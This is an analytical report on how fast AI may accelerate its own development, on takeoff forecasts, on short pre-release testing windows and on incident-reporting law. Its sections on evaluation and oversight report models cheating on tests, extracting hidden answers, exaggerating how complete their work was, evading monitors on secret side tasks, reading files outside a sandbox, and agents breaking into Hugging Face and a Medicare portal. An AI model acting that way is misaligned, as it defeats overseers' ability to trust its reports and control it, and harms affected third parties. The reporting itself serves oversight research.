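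A 26% share also can't be converted directly into a speedup. If that part of the work took no time and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate is higher, which makes sense if AI also helps a great deal with the research that people still lead. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the gain comes from AI assisting people and little from AI working alone.

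### What AI can do without help

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and choose the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks had needed human intervention.

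Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that popular forecasts exaggerate what AI can do. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. The task lengths that forecasters infer from AI's index scores are 33 times his figure for OpenAI and 41 times his figure for Google.

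Part of this gap comes from which humans the AI is compared with. METR's horizons are based on the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. If the expert is a full ten times faster, a three- or fourfold gap remains. Naam's stronger evidence is that OpenAI's horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from benchmarks had predicted.

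These figures are good evidence that AI can't yet run research projects alone. They conflict less with METR's doubling, because a researcher who must correct an agent every 15 minutes can still get much more done than one without an agent.

Kirgis and colleagues tested more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly. Two cases are too few to generalize from, and Anthropic has trained stronger models since. But the result fits Anthropic's statement in April that AI was speeding up the engineering more than the judgement about what to research.

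### A steadier trend across the industry

If AI had doubled the pace of research at every leading company, the best public models should be improving much faster, but so far their progress has sped up only slightly. In Epoch's September data, the highest score on its Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year.

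This can be true even if METR is right about Anthropic. Epoch's trend follows the best public model from any company, so it leaves out the unreleased models that raised METR's estimate. Naam argues that Anthropic was also catching up with its competitors, and a company can double its own pace that way without speeding up the leading edge. The next few releases should help settle this. If Anthropic's internal models are as good as their scores suggest, the public trend should steepen once models of that quality come out.

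Epoch has also found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. That speedup began before coding agents were doing much of the work, so a sharp increase in pace does not have to come from AI-assisted research. This is another reason for caution about METR's 80%.

A company can also seem to be speeding up when it releases the same improvements in smaller, more frequent steps. To avoid this false impression, in one of its methods for testing whether the pace had changed, Epoch AI drew a line between successive record-holders instead of keeping the score flat until the next release.

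### Is the loop self-sustaining?

AI could double the pace of research once without making it keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on Epoch's index adds about 9% to research productivity, and that self-sustaining acceleration would require 15%. These gains compound, so over 14 points, about a year's progress at the frontier, research would become 3.3 times as productive at 9% per point and 7.1 times as productive at 15%.

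Naam has argued that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On Cunningham and colleagues' estimates, it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger. This difference affects how much the November assessment should change anyone's mind. If it persuaded someone that AI adds twice as much to research as they had thought, Cunningham and colleagues' 9% would become 18%, which is above their threshold, but Naam's loop would still have to be 2.5 to 5 times stronger.

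METR's assessment does not justify that revision by itself, because METR measured how fast Anthropic's models are improving, not how much each improvement adds to research. Models can improve faster for a while even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself, as long as the company keeps adding staff and chips. Still, the assessment makes a weak loop somewhat less likely than it seemed in the summer, because METR thinks AI's share of the acceleration has grown and saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. METR is not confident about the bottlenecks, since its understanding of them changed several times during the work.

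Kwa's formulas also suggest that better coding alone will not speed up AI research much more. If computing power stayed fixed and AI helped only with coding, Anthropic would have to produce about 12 times as much code as before to double its research pace, and about 155 times as much to quadruple it. Further acceleration would have to come increasingly from AI choosing experiments and interpreting results. Anthropic's researchers told METR they saw "signs of life" in autonomous research, but in October AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

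## How fast do forecasters expect a takeoff to be?

Most published AI forecasts are dates, and a date alone doesn't show how long a takeoff would last. Forecasters also predict the dates of different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several, including the first AI with a particular ability, the first impact on the physical world, the end of human involvement in AI research, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. A headline with the words "within a year" could refer to any of these.

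Two of the most detailed estimates of duration itself come from 2025, before METR found signs that an AI company was speeding up.

### The estimates of 2025

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over its own development. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario. A supplement on takeoff speed divides the process into four milestones. The first, in March 2027, is a superhuman coder, which can do the work of the company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. A superhuman AI researcher follows in August, a vastly better one in November and general superintelligence in December, nine months after the first milestone.

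Each milestone had a speed-up factor, the number of weeks people without AI would need to match one week of the company's progress in algorithms. The factor was 5 for the superhuman coder and 25, 250 and 2,000 for the milestones after it. The forecasters estimated how long people alone would need for each step, then divided by the speed-up to get its duration. At a factor of 250, a century of human work takes less than five months. The short takeoff therefore depends heavily on factors that nobody could measure, and halving all of them would stretch it from nine months to eighteen.

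Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario was also faster than their own central estimates. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later because the range of possible dates has a long tail on the late side.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought forecast progress from a later starting point, when AI can do all of AI research, and assumed that the number of chips stays fixed. They gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress at the recent pace would then happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. Three years is a little less than the time between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra.

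Their answer depends mainly on how much faster research becomes on the first day of full automation, on the returns to research effort (r), and on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. They had little direct evidence on any of these, so their range is wide. Their estimates leave about a 40% chance that even fully automated research would bring no more than three years of progress in a year. The takeoff in AI 2027 is much more extreme, since a 250-fold speedup means almost five years of human-paced progress in algorithms every week.

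### Dates that moved later and then earlier

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model with later dates. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes Kokotajlo as saying that things were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario", and gives his forecast as around 2030. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) reports the model's central dates as May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. An automated coder is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

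The gap of three years and two months between the two central dates may not be how long forecasters expect a takeoff to last. Suppose a takeoff is equally likely to run from 2028 to 2029, from 2031 to 2041, or from 2040 to 2041. The median start is 2031 and the median end is 2041, ten years apart, although two of the three possible takeoffs last only a year.

By April 2026, forecasts were moving earlier instead. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier. Because the start and end of the expected takeoff shifted by similar amounts, its timing changed, with little sign of a change in speed.

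One reason was that Kokotajlo now expected METR's time horizon to double every four months instead of every five and a half. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him enough to lower his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the milestone about six months closer.

The group itself disliked relying so heavily on this threshold. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, noted that perhaps no finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. In August they came to prefer a method that starts from how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. They subtract 1 from this speed-up, since 1 means no help, and extrapolate how quickly the remainder doubles. A programmer who works twice as fast with AI would work three times as fast after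 one doubling and five times as fast after two. The new method made their dates only slightly earlier.

### The update of November 2026

Five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately and substantially slowed development. The assessment had changed their minds more than anything else. They define the arrival of such a researcher roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029.

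They also gave a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks, enough to automate all white-collar work. They forecast dates, but those dates imply that they expect the step from superhuman researcher to superhuman performance at virtually all tasks to take months in many cases. The closest they come to forecasting a duration is citing a toy model by Davidson, in which superintelligence arrives in around a year if there is a software intelligence explosion.

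Their main input was the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that METR's figures imply. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The speed-up also came five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), the team's reproduction of the scenario's trend reached 1.7 only around April 2027.

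Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs with an AI speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much of its AI research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
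| Extrapolation of employees' estimates of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date has the weakest support. It comes from selecting a small share of a model's runs, and the authors think that model went wrong somewhere but have not worked out where. The date moves later when the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. The research-taste method does better in this respect because it needs no further acceleration from automation, but it needs a way to turn benchmark scores into a measure of scientific judgement. The authors say that they wrote quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions.

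Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the change but thinks some people are overreacting. He estimates the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He warns that when growth is exponential, a small error in estimating the acceleration can greatly shift the predicted date.

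### What Christiano now expects

Paul Christiano, whose definition of a slow takeoff many people adopted after 2018, gave three public lectures in November 2026 and an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. News coverage focused on the danger that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano said this was possible, but he gave several estimates with different conditions.

Patel (2026) asked Paul Christiano in an interview how likely a takeover was. He said the coming year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly worse if developers went full speed ahead without precautions that slowed them down. If they did not slow down, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three.

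In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, with much of that risk after the first year. If people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at roughly 50%. In a takeover, as he defines it, AI systems pursuing their own goals would make the decisions on Earth, and people who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen against the US military. He stresses that he has no quantitative model and that any number he gives is a subjective opinion.

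His one-in-three estimate runs from November 2026 to the arrival of superintelligence, and he gives no separate duration for the takeoff. But AI could not yet run AI research alone that autumn, so in this scenario it would have to go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it in less than a year. AI would have to automate AI research soon, as he thinks it has already begun to do with mathematics. Training inside a data centre would also have to be able to produce a system that outcompetes people outside it, which Narayanan doubts.

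Christiano has changed his view of timing. In 2023 he told Patel that AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy, had about a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. Superintelligence is a different milestone, but a one-in-three chance of it within a year is still a large change from those estimates.

It is less clear that Christiano has changed his mind about speed. If superintelligence arrived by November 2027 and doubled world output within a year, the takeoff would be fast by his 2018 definition, because output would not first have doubled over four years. But he already gave a hard takeoff a 30% chance in 2022, so his current estimate could reflect much the same view of speed with an earlier start. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks Christiano might have described much the same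 world in 2016, apart from the timing.

Christiano's short-term fears are unusual even among people who worry about AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a consensus in that community that the most extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. Ajeya Cotra's view is close to his, and the magazine quotes her as saying that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

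### Slower forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed a large panel of experts in April and May 2026. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting many kinds of events, gave a median of 2047.

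The 2050 figure leaves out the one-in-five chance of no AGI this century. With that chance included, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Their definition is also demanding, since AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A single occupation in which AI fell short could delay AGI for years after AI had taken over AI research. An expert could therefore expect superhuman AI researchers in the early 2030s and AGI in 2050, a takeoff of almost twenty years, but we can't tell from the survey's AGI dates how many do.

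The panel answered before METR's November assessment. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a good reason to expect earlier dates in the next survey, although benchmark scores improve more easily than performance in every office job.

After the November reports, the AI researcher Ege Erdil discussed the future with Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gave around a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo over 50%, that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil takes a fast takeoff seriously but expects a much longer timeline, with a median of 2040 for full automation. They agreed that the difference between their probabilities was not huge and that either one justified a serious plan.

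Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) addresses one reader's objection that people who use AI at work every day see no sign of this. Patel partly agrees. He has argued for a year and a half that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, and he does not think a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. His forecast therefore depends on developers overcoming this weakness within about three years.

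Ramez Naam doubts that even fully autonomous self-improvement would become a runaway loop without a major conceptual breakthrough. He does expect very rapid progress, and superhuman ability in fields such as mathematics where a computer can check the answers. He also points out that Anthropic's chart of its AI research showed no tasks that AI had completed autonomously. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's essay, is unsure whether there will be an intelligence explosion, but thinks the AI of 2040 will "look godlike" either way.

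### Which disagreements are real?

| Forecaster | Start | End | Duration | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 scenario | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | 9 months | AI speeds up progress in algorithms 5-fold, rising to 2,000-fold |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | AI does all AI research | More than three years' progress | Under a year (about 60% likely) | Software improves enough on fixed chips |
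| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | About 3 years between central dates | The model's central dates are a fair guide to the gap |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, probably in 2027 | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | Not stated; often months | METR is right about AI's effect; no deliberate slowdown |
| Christiano, November 2026 | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Within a year (about one in three) | Developers do not slow down |
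| Patel, November 2026 | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 | Developers overcome the models' weak learning |
| Erdil, November 2026 | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | An explosion before 2029 is unlikely |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Date of the survey | AGI in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

The figures in the last four rows are measured from the date of the forecast, so they include the wait before the takeoff as well as the takeoff itself. Much of the difference between "2027" and "2050" comes from comparing a machine that is superhuman at AI research with one that outperforms professionals in every office job. Lifland and colleagues also assume no deliberate slowdown, while the panel could allow for one, so someone who expected governments to halt frontier development next year could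 agree with both forecasts.

But different definitions don't explain the whole gap. AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks is about as demanding a milestone as the panel's AGI, and Lifland and colleagues think it may well arrive before 2028. The panel's median is more than twenty years later. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed even about the same event with the same deadline, so they must read the evidence differently.

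Much of that disagreement is over which measurements to trust. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate from Anthropic's index scores and METR's estimate of AI's contribution, while Naam gives more weight to how often AI finishes real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google without help. Neither kind of data measures AI's ability to choose the right research to do, which the fast forecasts depend on most.

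The forecasts for 2027 should be easy to check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on the online shop Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. The filtered model can be checked even earlier, because half of its runs produce a superhuman AI researcher by February.

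## How long does it take people to check a model?

Lifland and colleagues think AI could go from running AI research to outperforming human experts at almost everything within months. Checking one model already takes weeks, and a careful experiment on what people can do with it takes most of a year. Developers rarely publish the full review time, from receiving a model to making a decision based on its evaluations. They more often disclose how long outside evaluators had with a model before its release.

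### Days with the model

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. The newspaper's sources said testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. Some testers of o3, a model OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week.

Others had longer. METR worked on o3 and the smaller o4-mini for 15 days by OpenAI's count, or three weeks by its own. Both figures appear in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list miclchen compiled from developers' and evaluators' documents. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen checked only some of the entries, though most entries quote the original wording. The table combines entries from this list with the figure for Claude Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

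| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
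| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

In the table, the time spent checking a model fell sharply between GPT-4 and o1-preview. Since then, it has varied between a few days and three weeks, with no steady decline. But the table covers only models whose developers or evaluators disclosed a duration, so typical checks could be longer or shorter.

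The developer also needs time to act on the results. METR received GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR finished checking o1-preview three days before its launch. A serious problem found that late would probably have forced OpenAI to choose between postponing the release and going ahead with a partial fix.

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks and evaluation methods. GPT-5 is the only model in the table that meets this minimum, and only if all the time up to its release is counted. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for half the minimum, and the UK institute had Opus 4.6 for less than a sixth of it.

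Evaluators who have too little time can fail to produce a result. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the launch. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it declined to give a formal assessment.

### What the evaluators could see

Evaluators' access to a model matters as much as the time they have to test it. In its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) could send requests to the final model and a "railfree" version, and could read the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire and told METR about incidents inside the company. METR did not have the model's weights or unrestricted access to OpenAI's systems.

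OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, and could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran three tests of its own in the ten business days it had. The model did particularly well at making a small language model train faster, but did worse than experts at open-ended research and conceptual argument. METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

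In ten business days, reviewers could spot-check the developer's evidence but could hardly reproduce it. Even METR's later eleven-week study of Anthropic relied on the company's own scores for unreleased models.

### The test that did not happen

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September 2026. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* attributes this to the Financial Times, which called it the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did get access.

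Anthropic had not publicly explained the decision when TNW published its article, and had not answered ITPro's questions for *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic says in its system card that outside evaluators contribute to its decisions about risk and release, which makes leaving out the UK body more puzzling. British officials fear that American companies are becoming more protectionist. Politics may have played a part, since the US government temporarily barred foreign users from two earlier Anthropic models in June, but nobody has shown that this was the reason.

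The episode may have been an exception. AISI had tested an early version of Mythos in April, and a government spokesperson said the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. But as Mondaq points out, the episode exposed a limit of voluntary testing. A developer can release its model without waiting for AISI to test it. A British parliamentary committee has since called for a law giving the institute a formal role.

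### Which checks can computers run?

Computers can do much of the testing. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI repeated earlier attacks to see whether any still worked, and used automated attackers to look for new ones. OpenAI also requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. Its safety documentation for Astra describes automatic monitoring of the model's full record of actions and reasoning.

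In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026). Automated monitors checked the agents' actions before they were carried out, a job people could not have done by hand.

Automation is particularly useful for finding rare faults. Anthropic's monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than one in 10,000 of the outputs it checked. A monitor has to examine about 30,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000. A computer can do that quickly, but a person still has to tell it what to look for and decide whether the faults it finds should stop a release.

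Experience with a model takes longer to accumulate. Anthropic thought Mythos 5.1 could not replace its research staff mainly because employees had used the model extensively in their daily work and had seen it state guesses as facts, exaggerate how complete its work was and ignore important instructions. But they had used it for less time than its predecessor, so Anthropic considered its evidence about the new model's alignment somewhat weaker.

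To learn whether AI would help a beginner carry out dangerous biological work, researchers have to watch beginners work in a laboratory. The one randomised trial of this kind ran from June to August 2025. In it, 153 novices attempted tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus, some with AI and the internet and the rest with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the central set of tasks, so the trial found no clear benefit from AI. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but those differences could have been due to chance.

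The researchers published these results in February 2026, when newer models had already replaced the ones they tested. GPT-5 had come out during the trial, and Claude Opus 4.6 came out that February. AI could help shorten the six months of analysis and writing, but the laboratory work would be much harder to shorten because it takes time for cells to grow and for beginners to learn.

As models improve, a reassuring result also goes out of date faster than an alarming one. If the models of mid-2025 had helped novices a great deal, we could reasonably assume that their successors would too. The lack of a clear benefit in 2025 is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

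### Tests that stop working

Automated tests also become less useful as models improve. METR's suite for measuring time horizons has 228 tasks, but only five take a skilled person 16 hours or more. METR therefore considers any measured horizon above 16 hours unreliable. Adding longer tasks is slow because a skilled person has to spend about 100 hours on a task to establish that it takes 100 hours, unless the evaluators rely on an estimate.

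Cheating makes the shortage worse. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tasks more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and over 270 hours if METR counted it as success. Discarding the cheating attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left.

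METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, relying instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. This approach is reasonable as long as progress stays close to the trend, but it could miss a sudden jump.

Anthropic did not run its automated AI research tasks on Mythos 5.1 because its recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of them. It has built a newer test from real problems its engineers solved. The model gets the company's code, logs and messages as they were at the time and has to find the cause of the problem. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. A company can keep making such tests from new problems, but outsiders cannot easily repeat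 them because they contain so much confidential material.

Government testers have the same difficulty. AISI has made its cybersecurity tests progressively harder since 2023, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version succeeded in six of ten about a month later. The newer version also completed AISI's second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. The tests could still measure some improvement, but a result from early April was out of date by mid-May.

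Testing dangerous models also requires better containment, which evaluators have to engineer in addition to running the tests. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its isolated environment to read files outside it, though Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. On 1 October, AISI described security changes to its own testing environment and the work that remained.

### Good behaviour that is hard to interpret

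Bengio, Clare and Prunkl warned in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025) that models' ability to recognise tests could make oversight harder, although the consequences outside the laboratory were still unclear. In 2026, METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and hid misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught this, because worse tendencies would probably have been visible too. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because training could have taught the model to avoid detection.

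It is hard to reassure METR with test results alone, because a model that misbehaves less might be better aligned or might only be better at hiding its misbehavior. METR says that telling the two apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional evaluation before release does not provide. More days with the same limited access would not solve the problem.

One partial solution is to read the model's reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. OpenAI has avoided training its models on whether this text looks acceptable, since that could teach them to conceal their intentions. But a model may also learn to control what it writes there. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling its reasoning text and at completing secret side tasks undetected. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model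 may be harder to monitor.

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model tries to complete a hidden task while another model monitors it. Mythos 5.1 succeeded without detection in 22% of attempts when it did not reason first, and in about 14% when it did. The earlier Mythos Preview succeeded in 15% of attempts in both settings, but against an older, weaker monitor. Anthropic concluded that the new model was not significantly better at undermining its oversight than Mythos Preview was when first deployed. That conclusion depends on Anthropic continuing to strengthen the monitor as the models improve.

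### Noticing trouble after it starts

Oversight also depends on how fast people notice a problem once a model is running. The Hugging Face break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, Hugging Face stopped the attack two days after detecting it, but did not know who was responsible when it disclosed it on 16 July.

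OpenAI did not know that its own agents were involved either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal alert followed on 19 July and that OpenAI found evidence implicating its agents on 20 July, nine days after the attack began. OpenAI announced the finding the next day. It later conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

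Investigating the incident took longer than the attack. METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days reconstructing what the agents had done, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The findings came out on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended.

The US government took much longer to learn of another incident. An AI agent gained access to a Medicare portal on 18 June, and the government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days later. That interval includes both noticing the access and reporting it, and the two dates do not show which took longer.

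A delay of half an hour can also be too long. Frontier describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which researchers put a hundred AI agents into a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing, and others copied it. Some agents noticed the cheating and complained to the organisers, and one sent a technical report that included a fix. About half an hour after the first agent found the trick, the rest of the contest had collapsed. The human organisers read the complaints only afterwards.

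The experiment shows that detecting a problem is useless if nobody can respond in time. The agents identified the fault, reported it and proposed a solution while the contest was still going on. A rule that automatically paused the contest after a credible complaint might have saved it. But agents could file false complaints to stop their rivals, and people would have to decide in advance what made a complaint credible. The experiment ran in an isolated system and the organisers could safely let it continue, so it does not show how people would react in an emergency.

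### Deadlines in law

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, aims to give governments more evidence about AI risks. SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Rule | What the developer must do | Deadline |
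|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Report a critical safety incident to the state | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53 | Warn an authority of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Publish a transparency report on a new frontier model | By the day of deployment |
| SB 53 | Send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Usually every three months |
| RAISE Act | Report a safety incident to the state | 72 hours |
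| EU code | Report serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Report a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Report a death | 10 days |
| EU code | Report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Deadlines for reporting incidents generally start when the developer discovers an incident or has good reason to think one has occurred. The nine days OpenAI took to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents would not have counted toward the deadline under SB 53. The law therefore puts more pressure on companies to report incidents quickly than to detect them quickly.

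Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape its controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that physically harmed nobody might not meet either condition.

The two state laws do not set a minimum time for testing before release. A developer can comply with SB 53's publication rule by releasing a model and its transparency report together, which gives outsiders no time to read the report before people start using the model. The EU code comes closest to setting a minimum. It describes 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations but does not impose a fixed waiting period.

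The quarterly summaries under SB 53 cover internal use, but Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so staff could already have moved from one model to the next by the time a summary arrived. International assessments take longer. Bengio and his colleagues published the first *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 as an annual review, but the evidence was changing so fast that they had to issue an update before the end of the year.

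## What would daily releases do to the time for oversight?

A review of a model is most useful while people are still using it. The leading AI companies now release a major model about once a month, and if recent trends continued, releases would become daily between 2029 and 2033. The time left for oversight would depend on what counts as a release and how much changes between releases.

### How often do new models come out?

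*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts 67 flagship text and reasoning models released by seven companies between March 2023 and July 2026. It excludes image and video models and treats models launched together as one release. The table gives the average number of days between releases.

| Year | All seven companies | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 38 | | |
| 2024 | 29 | 103 | 116 |
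| 2025 | 14 | 52 | 55 |
| 2026, to July | 8 | 35 | 29 |

Combining all companies' releases exaggerates the trend. If four companies each release a model every 40 days, one comes out every ten days on average. If four more companies start releasing at the same pace, the average gap falls to five days, even though no company has sped up. Segreto notes this himself. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are better evidence of acceleration, and they show releases about three to four times as frequent as in 2024.

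The industry total does matter to METR and AISI, because they test models from several companies. Their workload grows whenever a new competitor appears.

Anthropic's summer launches fit a roughly monthly rhythm. It released Fable 5 on 9 June, Opus 5 in July, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, an average of 35 days apart. Segreto's list omits at least one release. He writes that Meta had released no frontier language model since April 2025, but Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026. Including it would shorten the industry's average time between releases by less than half a day.

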